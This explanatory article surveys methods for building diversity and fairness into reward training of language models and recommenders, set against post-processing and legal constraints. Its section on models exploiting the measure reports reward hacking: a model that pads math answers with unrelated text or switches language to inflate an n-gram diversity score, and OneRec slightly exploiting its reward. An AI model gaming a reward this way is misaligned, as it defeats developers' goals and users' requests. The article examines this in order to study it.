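A reward model makes it practical to train on human judgements. People compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns from those comparisons to score the millions of new answers that training produces. Its scores are less reliable for answers unlike the ones people compared, so developers often add a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the original model.

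### How rewards reduce variety

Suppose three recipes are equally good answers to a request for dinner ideas. A model gets the same expected reward whether it offers all three equally often or always offers the first. The reward therefore gives no incentive for variety, and training can reduce variety by chance, because a recipe that happens to come up more often also gets more reinforcement.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of diversity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. On a test of novelty, the model gave an average of 5.28 different answers per prompt before reward training and 2.08 after training with GRPO on quality alone.

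The remedy is to reward each answer for what it adds to its group. Suppose a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem. Two use the same correct method, A, one uses a different correct method, B, and one is wrong, so the group contains two correct methods. Removing either answer that uses A still leaves two methods, so neither of those answers adds anything, while removing the answer that uses B leaves only one, so that answer adds one method.

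As with a video's contribution to a varied list, no fixed score for each answer can capture this. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, instead treat the whole set as one output. If the model draws $n$ answers independently and $f$ scores the set, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb E\big[f(y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]=\mathbb E\Big[\big(f(y_1,\dots,y_n)-b\big)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i)\Big],$$

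where $b$ is a baseline. The set-level objective needs neither a gradient nor a separate term for each answer.

This works for diversity because the goal concerns sets of that size. It doesn't correct the batch bias in group fairness, where the goal concerns everyone the model judges, not just the few in a batch.

### Rules for sharing the credit

If the reward counts distinct correct methods, a repeat of method A gets the same credit as a wrong answer. Practical training methods therefore combine diversity with quality in different ways.

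Li, Zhang and colleagues propose DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality by its average distance from the other answers. A classifier decides whether two answers mean the same thing. In the group of four, each copy of A differs from two of the other three answers, so it keeps two thirds of its reward. B keeps all of its reward. The wrong answer also differs from the rest, but it earns nothing because its quality is zero.

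*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares answers using their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It calculates each answer's average similarity to the others in its group, $m_i$, and defines the group's diversity as the average of $-\log(1+m_i)$. Each answer's credit is the group's diversity with that answer minus the diversity without it. Training multiplies this credit by a chosen weight and adds it to the answer's usual advantage.

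Poly-EPO uses a language model to sort answers into clusters by strategy. It scores a set of answers by multiplying their average reward by the number of clusters they fall into, divided by the number of answers. To save computation, the method draws one group of answers and forms many smaller sets from it. For example, eight answers give 70 sets of four. An answer's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of all the sets.

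For the group of four, these rules give the following credits. The calculation assumes that a correct answer earns 1, that copies have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, and that Poly-EPO uses sets of two:

| Rule | Each copy of A | B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct correct methods added | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DARLING | +0.08 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| SetPO, diversity credit only | −0.14 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
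| Poly-EPO | 0 | +0.17 | −0.17 |

All the rules favour B over A. SetPO's diversity credit does not depend on correctness, so the usual advantage must outweigh it to discourage the wrong answer. Whether it does depends on the credit's weight.

Poly-EPO can also reward a wrong answer. Suppose the method uses sets of three, and the group is three copies of A and one wrong answer that uses a new strategy. The wrong answer then gets an advantage of +0.028, and each copy of A gets −0.009. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a promising strategy may fail several times before it works. They argue that adding a diversity bonus to each answer's reward discourages such attempts as the model improves. With a bonus weight of 0.5 and diversity between 0 and 1, a wrong answer can't get a positive advantage once more than half of the model's answers are correct.

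Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, avoid a separate measure of similarity. Their method keeps the parts of a reward apart, such as the results of individual tests on a computer program. The model writes three answers in one output, so it can take the earlier ones into account when it writes the next. The reward for a set $S$ is

$$R(S)=\mathbb E_{w}\Big[\max_{y\in S}\,w^{\top}r(y)\Big],$$

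where $r(y)$ lists the answer's scores and $w$ is a random set of weights that add up to 1. All three answers share the result.

Suppose a route through a maze can collect gold or diamonds but not both. Three routes that all collect gold have an average best score of 0.5, because the weight on gold averages 0.5. If one of them collects diamonds instead, the set has a suitable route whichever weight is larger, and the average rises to 0.75. But under this measure, two programs that pass the same tests count as identical, even if they use different algorithms.

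### Results on language models

DARLING improved both variety and quality in its developers' tests. Training used 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight answers to each:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Different answers per prompt | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reward for quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and another language model picks the better answer. On a separate set of hard prompts, DARLING scored 31.1 and training on quality alone scored 33.9, but the margins of error overlap.

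The result also depends on whether the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation. A reward model might score two answers 0.50 and 0.51, a difference that is mostly noise, and the division turns those scores into advantages of −1 and +1. When DARLING kept this division, the model gave only 3.35 different answers per prompt. Most of the gain in variety over quality-only training therefore came from combining the diversity reward with an advantage calculation that omits the division.

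On math problems, researchers often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. A model that repeats one method gains little from extra attempts. For a model with four billion parameters, DARLING raised average pass@1 on four competition tests by 3.5 percentage points and pass@128 by 7.6 points.

Adding SetPO to GRPO raised the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six tests from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO, a stronger training method, produced a smaller gain, from 51.7% to 53.8%. In a number puzzle with several possible solutions, training with seven answers per prompt raised the number of problems on which the model found at least two solutions from 351 to 415.

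Orney and colleagues tested the credit rule most directly, by comparing Poly-EPO with a method that used the same clusters but gave each answer its own diversity bonus. Poly-EPO's pass@k kept rising as attempts increased, with gains of up to 20%. From about 32 attempts, the per-answer method and ordinary GRPO both did worse than the untrained model. Poly-EPO and the per-answer method judged diversity in the same way, so scoring whole sets made a difference.

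More variety can reduce the quality of a single answer. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GRPO did better than Vector Policy Optimization when the model had one attempt, but worse when it had more. In a reading task, GRPO's best-of-three score was lower than Vector Policy Optimization's (0.763 compared with 0.779), even when Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues gave GRPO three times as many outputs per prompt during training.

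The results were less favourable on the maze test, where both kinds of reward training made the model worse when it had 30 attempts. Its average best score was 0.714 without reward training, 0.593 with Vector Policy Optimization and 0.432 with GRPO. Vector Policy Optimization also didn't help when the parts of the reward nearly always agreed, because there were few trade-offs for the answers to cover.

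These teams tested their own methods on different models and tasks, so comparing their gains doesn't show which method is best. The evidence is stronger for their shared claim that a reward can include a set-level objective without making answers worse overall.

### Changing the reward for a video feed

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has tried reward training on a live recommender. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that replaces the usual retrieval and ranking stages by generating short codes for videos. At the time, the model handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps.

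OneRec first learns to predict videos from past viewing data. That data comes from the old recommender, which limits what the model can learn by imitation. Kuaishou therefore adds a reward model that combines signals such as viewing, likes and comments into one score for each user. For a random 1% of the users in its training data, the system generates 512 video recommendations each, scores them and uses the scores to update OneRec.

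The company found that without filters applied afterwards, OneRec showed many more viral videos from accounts that repurpose or clip other material. It changed the reward instead of keeping the filters. When the share of these videos exceeds a chosen limit, the new rule multiplies their reward by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, a reward of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and OneRec is then less likely to generate that video.

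This cut the exposure of those videos by 9.59%, while watch time and time spent in the app stayed stable. If the cut is relative, videos that had made up 20% of exposure would still make up about 18%. The result comes from Kuaishou's own test, and the method still needs a classifier to identify the videos and a person to choose the limit. Kuaishou argues that changing the reward keeps the system consistent, whereas a rule at one stage of a traditional pipeline often causes a new problem at another. The test shows that the new reward works, but it doesn't compare it with a filter aimed at the same reduction.

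Most of OneRec's improvement in a week-long test on 5% of traffic came from combining reward training with a selection step after generation. The model alone roughly matched the old system, with 0.01% more time in the main app and 2% fewer likes. When the reward model also selected from OneRec's outputs, time in the app rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.43%.

### When the model exploits the measure

The main danger of training on a reward is that a model can raise its reward without serving the goal. DARLING's developers saw this happen when they replaced their classifier with a simple measure, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other answers.

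A solution with 100 such sequences, 40 of them unique, has a diversity of 0.4. If the model adds 100 more unique sequences that are unrelated to the problem, the solution's diversity rises to 0.7. In competition mathematics, the model learned to do something similar, often by switching to another language or writing about how difficult the problem was. Average pass@1 fell to 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for quality alone and 26.9% for DARLING's classifier.

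A re-ranker using the same crude measure would also choose some bad answers, but it wouldn't train the model to write them. Reward training repeats the mistake over thousands of updates, so the model produces more answers that exploit the measure's flaws.

The simplest reply is to use a better measure. DARLING's classifier judges meaning, so changing only the wording should earn no extra reward. Even so, a model may learn to satisfy the classifier in unwanted ways. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets, with no explanation. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" in all four attempts. After training with DARLING, it suggests three different shops in four attempts, but explains each choice at length despite the request.

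Developers can also limit how much a model gains from diversity. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a model on mathematics problems without an answer key, treating the most common final answer as correct. A response that agrees with that answer earns between 0.5 and 1, and one that gives another valid answer earns between −1 and −0.5. Novelty only affects where a response falls within its range, so a novel response with a different answer always scores lower than one that agrees with the most common answer.

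They also analyse a simpler case in which the program knows which answers are correct. If two answers can differ by at most 1, the best model under the combined reward gives only correct answers when the diversity weight is below 0.5. It also uses every correct method, provided that answers differ more between methods than within them. This supports using diversity as a tie-breaker, but it assumes reliable measures of correctness and difference.

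In their experiments, the novelty reward accounted for only part of the improvement. After training on one set of competition problems, their method reached 17.1% pass@1 on a later competition, compared with 4.6% for a method that rewards only agreement with the majority. It still reached 15.9% without the novelty reward, but only 6.6% without a separate term that keeps the model's word choices varied. Limiting novelty also doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong, because training then rewards the error.

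A test of OneRec, Kuaishou's video recommendation model, shows why developers should check the goal separately from the reward. Kuaishou trained the model to increase the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. Updating it on its own latest outputs, instead of the original model's, raised that prediction by 5.6% but raised time in the app by only 0.04%. The company attributes the small rise in app time partly to the model slightly exploiting the reward.

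The sampling method can create a similar problem. OneRec sometimes generates codes that don't match any video, and reward training made this happen more than half the time. When Kuaishou added a reward for valid codes but applied it only to the five most probable outputs out of 128, those five were soon all valid, but the share of valid outputs across all 128 rose at first and then fell. When it chose the five at random, overall validity reached 95%, because the model could no longer increase its reward by improving only its most probable outputs.

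## The case that priorities and law decide the placement

A reward can include almost anything that a person or program can score, and developers have had methods for training under fairness constraints since at least 2018. Yet many companies still add fairness and diversity after training. Another explanation is that they do so because of what they value, how they divide the work and what the law allows. Most of the researchers whose work supports this view were not trying to explain re-ranking, but they describe the pressures that lead to it.

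### Substitutes for satisfaction

Long-term satisfaction is the best counterexample to a purely mathematical explanation, because it doesn't meet the requirements of a training loss either, yet companies train for it through substitutes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as likes, comments or viewing time. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, when the spread of misleading thumbnails led it to switch to expected watch time.

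*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a closer substitute. A platform asks a small share of its users whether a post was worth their time, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Stray and colleagues, who include employees of Meta, Google and Spotify, say the method is common in industry. They warn that the predictions are still proxies and that a company has to keep checking them against real answers.

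The same approach can work for diversity. People judge whether a set of news articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and a model learns to predict their judgments of new sets. The satisfaction example shows that companies can work around a missing measurement when they want to. Doing so for diversity would take more work, because Stray and colleagues note that scoring whole lists is more complicated and takes more resources than scoring posts separately.

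Facebook provides more direct evidence that priorities matter. In early 2021, it used survey answers to train models that classified posts as good or bad for the world. According to Narayanan, the first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. It did so even though it had the labels, a working model and a way to use it in ranking. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, likewise argues that business models drive the design of feeds, and that the safest choices are sometimes not the most profitable.

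Narayanan thinks profit is only part of the explanation. He argues that Facebook's engineers try to stay neutral between kinds of content and trust that they can learn what users want from data. An engineer with those beliefs would see a preference for certain content as an exception to the main model. Narayanan lists fairness to creators and variety in posters and topics among the adjustments that platforms make after predicting engagement.

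### When the fairness team arrives

The division of work inside companies also favours late changes. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies. The legal team told them early which personal characteristics a model could not use. The fairness team typically joined only after the model had entered online testing, and most of the engineers could decide whether to follow its advice. One engineer said their team would normally remove a single feature on request, but a change that required a lot of work would need a broader discussion.

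By that stage, adding a rule to the output is usually easier than changing the loss and retraining, especially as engineers keep revising what they mean by fairness. In a typical project, they eventually write more than five new measures for the product, and some have to consider thousands of user groups.

Speed also matters after release. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Models to Systems* that many platforms, including X, rank items by a weighted sum of predictions because practitioners can easily understand and adjust it. Facebook once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, but cut that weight to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation.

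US lenders organise the work differently. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists for *The Fair Lending Model*. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated compliance team. Lenders commonly sort models by risk and review the input features. Some keep a red list of forbidden features, a yellow list of those that need more analysis and a green list of those clearly connected to credit. Lenders also test the riskiest models for differences between groups.

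Black and colleagues attribute much of this work to regulatory supervision. Financial regulators can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, while the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission relies almost entirely on complaints to enforce the main federal law against job discrimination. The contrast with recommender companies suggests that regulation can move fairness work to an earlier stage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because approving a loan is a simpler decision than assembling a feed.

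Interviewees may also overstate their fairness work because it is socially desirable, as *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) warns. Its participants came mostly from teams of 4 to 12 people, so its findings may not apply to large companies with dedicated fairness staff.

### Conflicts between fairness measures

A company can't train for fairness until it chooses a measure, and the common measures conflict. Suppose again that 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in group B. This time, the lender's model approves 80% of those who would repay in each group, and 80% of the people it approves in each group do repay:

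| Group | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| B | 32 of 40 | 8 of 60 | 13% |

The model has equal true positive rates and equal precision, but applicants who would default are more than twice as likely to get a loan if they belong to group A. This follows from the definitions. If $p$ is the share of a group that would repay, $t$ is the true positive rate and $v$ is the precision, then

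$$\text{false positive rate}=t\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}.$$

When $p$ differs between groups but $t$ and $v$ are equal, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model approves no one who would default or no one who would repay. Outside those two cases, a lender has to decide which of the three rates may differ.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, and its developer, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that mathematics can't settle such disagreements. Which error matters more depends on the setting. An employer does a little extra work when a program wrongly passes a résumé on to the interview stage, but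 a defendant wrongly labeled dangerous may stay in jail.

No re-ranker or loss can equalise all three rates, so the conflict is the same wherever a developer enforces the goal. But post-processing is easier to change if a company expects to change its mind. Selbst and colleagues criticise both papers that add a fixed definition of fairness to the training objective and papers that offer a "fair wrapper" for any classifier, because a definition that suits hiring may not suit a court. Their criticism weakens the argument that one fairness layer can serve many products.

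They also point out that people often make the final decision. Suppose a program recommends detaining 30% of each group before trial. If judges release a third of those people in group A but follow every recommendation in group B, they detain 20% of one group and 30% of the other. Changing the program's loss or adjusting its scores would not address the judges' behaviour.

### Missing and unreliable group data

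Measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. In the United States, credit card companies can't ask applicants about their race, but they must show that their decisions don't discriminate. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) note in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* that a company can estimate group membership from other information, but that such estimates can understate discrimination.

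One proposal for protecting privacy is to randomise the data as it is collected. The procedure records each person's true group with a known probability and a wrong one otherwise, so nobody can be certain of anyone's group from the record. Suppose two groups are equally large, the records are right 75% of the time, and a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A quarter of the people recorded as A actually belong to B, so the approval rate is 55% for recorded A and, by the same calculation, 45% for recorded B. The measured gap is 10 percentage points, half the true gap. The lender knows the error rate, so it can correct the measured gap by doubling it. This also doubles the sampling error, so the lender needs about four times as many applicants for the same precision.

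Post-processing is riskier with such records. Suppose a program closes the measured gap by refusing one in eleven approved people recorded as A and approving one in eleven refused people recorded as B. Both recorded groups then have a 50% approval rate, but the rates for the true groups are about 57% and 43%, because the program changed many decisions for people in the wrong group. A lender that checks only the recorded groups would miss the remaining gap.

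Training can avoid this mistake. Mozannar and colleagues prove that if a model doesn't use the recorded group in its decisions, eliminating the gap between the recorded groups also eliminates it between the true groups. In practice, training rarely eliminates the measured gap, and the true gap can be larger than the small one that remains. Their full method therefore trains a model under fairness limits and then applies a post-processing step that accounts for errors in the records. Unreliable data makes a simple post-processing step harder to trust, but a carefully designed one can still help.

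### What the law allows

US anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A separate approval threshold for each group uses group membership in every decision, so it is especially open to a claim of disparate treatment. Using group data only during training keeps it out of individual decisions, but that alone doesn't make a method lawful.

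Lenders can also search for a less discriminatory model. Suppose two models both predict repayment correctly 80% of the time, but the gap in approval rates between groups is 9 percentage points with one and 5 with the other. A lender can choose the second, using group data only to test the models. Employers have a similar reason to search, because they can lose a disparate impact case by refusing to use an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative, as Selbst and colleagues explain. In lending, Black and colleagues found that companies varied widely in how they searched.

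After Black and colleagues finished their interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recently removed disparate impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change gives lenders less reason to look for gaps, but it doesn't make separate thresholds legally safer. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act itself as prohibiting disparate impact, so the new rule doesn't settle whether lenders can still be liable for it.

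Similar concerns affect recommender systems. Hsu and colleagues describe a job site where one group prefers attractive-sounding jobs and another prefers jobs that match its experience. The site could give more weight to clicks for the first group and to applications for the second. But companies commonly use the same weights for everyone to avoid disparate treatment, and those weights tend to suit the majority. Not every company is this cautious about the law. LinkedIn's recruiter search used candidates' gender to reorder its results.

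The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year and reduce them, for instance by adapting their recommender systems. Stray and colleagues, writing when the law was still a draft, observed that companies generally make such changes after building a system. That timing favours re-ranking and filters. They contrast this with requirements that apply during design, and cite a German law that sets content diversity obligations for platforms.

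The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective, and they must delete the sensitive data when the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The European Commission's original proposal for the 2026 Digital Omnibus extended this permission to other AI systems. The deletion requirement is easier to meet by correcting bias during training than by using a re-ranker that needs ethnicity data for as long as it runs.

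US federal purchasing rules affect chatbots more than lending models. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing material such as the model's standing instructions or test results, and the order discourages agencies from demanding the model's parameters. A written instruction is easier to disclose than a preference learned through training, but also easier for a buyer to object to. A hidden rule that adds diversity to users' prompts would be particularly hard to defend under this order.

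### Whether a separate rule is easier to check

Engineers can reply that a separate layer is good design whatever the reason for adopting it, because others can inspect, test and reverse it. The claim about testing is strong, because a company can apply a re-ranking rule to a random half of its users and compare the results across both halves while using the same model. Stray and colleagues also describe companies limiting how far later product changes may reduce diversity, so that another team doesn't accidentally undo the improvement.

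An engineer can inspect a rule more easily than predict its effects. In Narayanan's simulation of a post spreading through a social network, making each user 10% less likely to see the post hardly changed how many people it reached, but a 20% reduction cut its reach to a tenth. Facebook easily lowered the weight on reshares but kept a high weight on comments. Narayanan suspects that the weight on comments continued to reward divisive posts, although he says the leaked documents can't confirm it.

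People outside the company can check even less. Narayanan notes that a demoted post still appears in followers' feeds, and that low reach is not suspicious because reach varies so much anyway. Publishing the code only partly helps. X's May release included the formula for repeated authors but not its settings, and Stray and colleagues point out that ranking code may reveal little without the posts and user data it works on. They discuss a public log that would record the purpose of each change, the evidence for it and what the company altered.

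A company can easily weaken a rule that is easy to reverse, as Facebook did with its model of what was bad for the world. Training the goal into the main model makes it harder to remove, but also harder to correct if it causes harm.

A bank examiner with access to a lender's decisions and data on applicants' demographic groups can compare approval rates whether the lender put fairness in the training loss or in a later step. A separate step makes it easier to find the cause of a gap, but whether anyone closes the gap depends more on the examiner's powers. According to Black and colleagues, US financial regulators can direct a lender to address weaknesses in its anti-discrimination work and can begin formal enforcement if it doesn't.

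## Does correcting predictions afterwards cost accuracy?

Enforcing fairness usually reduces accuracy somewhat, whether a developer does it during training or afterward. Supporters of in-training methods argue that enforcing it afterward reduces accuracy more, because a later step can only use the scores it receives. Researchers have examined this claim most closely for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Their results mostly favour correcting the scores afterward, provided that the original scores are good and the program has data on each person's group.

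### A threshold for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the best-known correction in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It leaves the trained model and its risk score unchanged and chooses an approval threshold for each group so that the groups' error rates match.

Suppose a lender's score has three levels, and each group contains 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default:

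| Score | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Medium | 40 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Low | 10 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

The most accurate rule approves people with high or medium scores in both groups. It classifies 85% of group A and 70% of group B correctly. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but the true positive rate is 90% in A and 60% in B.

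The score predicts repayment less accurately in group B, so no threshold can raise B's true positive rate to 90% without approving most of the group's defaulters. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to make worse decisions about group A. It can approve everyone in A with a high score and a random 20% of the rest. That approves 50 + 10 = 60 people who would repay and 20 who would default, the same as in group B, and lowers accuracy in group A to 70%.

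The lottery is necessary because equalized odds requires two rates to match, and moving one threshold changes both. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker goal, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. In the example, the lender could then approve group A applicants with high scores and a quarter of those with medium scores, which keeps accuracy in that group at 77.5%. With a finer score, the lender could use a higher threshold for group A instead of a lottery.

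Under equalized odds, the group with the least informative score limits accuracy for everyone. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data about that group.

### When the correction is nearly optimal

A perfect score would be each person's true probability of repaying, given their group and everything in their file. Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting this score produces a predictor at least as accurate as any other that satisfies equalized odds.

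The proof starts with any fair rule that uses the whole file. For each applicant, the lender applies that rule to the file of a random person from the same group with the same perfect score. Both people have the same chance of repaying, so the swap doesn't change the rule's accuracy or error rates on average. The new rule depends only on the applicant's score and group, which is the same information a correction uses.

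Real scores are imperfect, so Hardt and colleagues also prove a bound:

$$\text{loss}(\text{corrected})\;\le\;\text{loss}(\text{best fair predictor})+2\sqrt2\,d.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the real score is from the perfect one. Among people in the same group with the same outcome, the two scores can put different shares above a given threshold, and $d$ is the largest such difference at any threshold. If $d$ is 1 percentage point and each error has a loss of 1, the corrected predictor's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair predictor.

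A lender can't calculate $d$, because it doesn't know anyone's true probability of repaying. The theorem supports training for accuracy first and correcting afterward, but only real data can show whether scores are usually good enough.

### When the correction fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which correcting predictions afterwards fails completely. Suppose that half of all people repay, and that group membership alone predicts repayment correctly 90% of the time and another feature, such as past payments, 80% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, the second feature is unrelated to the group.

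When group membership and past payments predict different outcomes, group membership is more often right. A model trained to make the fewest yes-or-no errors therefore approves everyone in one group, refuses everyone in the other and ignores past payments. The correction receives only each person's decision and group, and the group now determines the decision. It can't distinguish between members of the same group, so it can equalise the error rates only by treating everyone alike, for instance by approving everyone, which is right half the time. A model that used past payments alone would have been right 80% of the time and would have satisfied equalized odds.

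The failure depends on the model reporting only a yes or no. If it reported probabilities, they would be:

| Group | Past payments | Probability of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Good | 97% |
| Favoured | Bad | 69% |
| Other | Good | 31% |
| Other | Bad | 3% |

Thresholds of 80% for the favoured group and 20% for the other would approve exactly the people with good past payments, so the correction would recover the fair predictor. This fits the theorem, which concerns a score close to the true probability rather than a yes-or-no prediction.

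The problem in Woodworth and colleagues' second example is harder to avoid. If the model can use only one feature, training selects group membership, even when the model is trained to predict probabilities. As with the small lending model that could use only one of two financial measures, no threshold can then recover the information missing from the score.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers generally have to consider fairness during training, but their own method also corrects predictions afterwards. It trains a model under approximate fairness constraints on half the data, then uses the other half to correct the remaining unfairness. They prove that this combination makes nearly the best possible use of limited data, while training under constraints alone does not. They also show that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier during training is computationally intractable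 in general, so practical in-training methods have to use an easier version of the goal.

### A comparison of 11,000 models

These examples show that correction can fail, but not how often. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared it with other methods on a large scale. Hardt had helped invent the correction, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but he and Cruz published their code and detailed results.

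They argue that two errors had made earlier comparisons unfair to correction:

1. **Unequal base models.** A new method might start from a better model than the correction does, so its higher accuracy may have nothing to do with how it enforces fairness.
2. **Unequal strictness.** Researchers usually apply the correction until the error rates match exactly, while most in-training methods leave a gap.

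The lending example shows how much the second error can matter. With exact equality, accuracy in group A fell to 70%. If the lender allowed a gap of 5 percentage points in each rate, it could approve 65 people in A who would repay and 15 who would default, raising accuracy to 75%. An in-training method that left the same gap would appear 5 points more accurate in that group than a strict correction, even if it had no real advantage.

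Common software offered only the strict version, so Cruz and Hardt wrote code that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap. It solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, usually in a few seconds.

To compare unequal base models, the researchers used a step they call unprocessing, which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses group thresholds for accuracy alone. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. Suppose model F, trained for fairness, has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 5 points, while model P, trained without fairness, has 82% and a gap of 20, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises F only to 81%, P still has the better underlying scores, and the researchers would expect P to be more accurate than F once they correct P to the same 5-point gap.

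Unprocessing hardly changes a model trained only for accuracy, because such a model's scores tend to mean the same thing in every group. For example, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay their loans, whichever group they belong to. The most accurate threshold is then the same for every group.

The study used six datasets. Five came from US census surveys and had between 0.6 million and 2.3 million rows, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The sixth covered medical care and had about 49,000 rows. Cruz and Hardt paired each of four common types of model with each of five fairness methods, including the reductions of Agarwal and colleagues. They trained each of the 20 combinations 50 times with different settings, making 1,000 models per task. Repeating the census tests with two racial groups instead of four brought the total to 11,000 models.

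For each task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one. They then corrected that model to every permitted gap, in steps of 1 percentage point, and compared it with the other models on new data. In every test, the corrected model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others at the same gap, within the margin of error.

The correction also took much less computation than some alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues' two reduction methods took 10 to 100 times as long as training the base model, a gradient boosting machine that combines many small decision trees. Another in-training method, FairGBM, added relatively little time, as did the correction.

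However, a model that uses a fairness method can still be the best one to correct. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, such a model was the most accurate after unprocessing. In two cases, the method had removed correlations with race from the data, and in the third, it was one of the reductions. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods may produce better scores simply because they use more computation. The results therefore support correcting the best available score, whether or not a fairness method helped produce it.

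The study also covers only one kind of fairness, equal error rates, and only tabular data, in which each person is a row of recorded facts. Cruz and Hardt think the correction did well because gradient boosting probably produces nearly optimal scores on such data. They thought the scores might be further from optimal on the smaller medical dataset. The correction still matched or beat the other methods there, but the margins of error were wide.

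### A later claim that training does better

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, report a comparison that favours training. Their method adds a penalty to the loss based on how much the predictions for two groups overlap. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of predictions in the two groups, the penalty is

$$-\log\frac{\left(\int p\,q\right)^2}{\int p^2\int q^2}.$$

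It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. The researchers tested it on Adult, a dataset of 45,222 people from the 1994 US census, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The gaps below are between men and women, in percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
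| No fairness method | 85.6% | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Correction afterward | 80.3% | 5.8 | 2.1 |

The penalty appears to give accuracy 3 points higher than the correction does, with almost the same gap in true positive rates. It also gives a smaller gap in positive predictions, but the correction wasn't designed to reduce that gap.

The comparison doesn't rule out either of the errors that Cruz and Hardt identified. Liu and colleagues don't say which model they corrected, and a simple calculation suggests that they either corrected a different model from the one in the first row or enforced more than equal true positive rates. If a developer randomly rejected some of the first model's positive predictions in the favoured group until the true positive rates matched, the model would miss at most another 8.4% of high earners. About 25% of the people in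 the data are high earners, so the extra misses would be at most 2.1% of everyone. The model would also make fewer false positive errors, so its accuracy would be at least 83.5%, about the same as with the penalty.

This calculation ignores sampling error and assumes that the published gap refers to final yes-or-no decisions. It shows that a loss of more than 5 points needs another explanation, but not that correction is better than the penalty. Liu and colleagues could check this by unprocessing their own model, correcting it to a gap of 2.3 points and comparing the two versions. They give only one result per method, on one dataset, so their comparison with correction doesn't cover other gaps.

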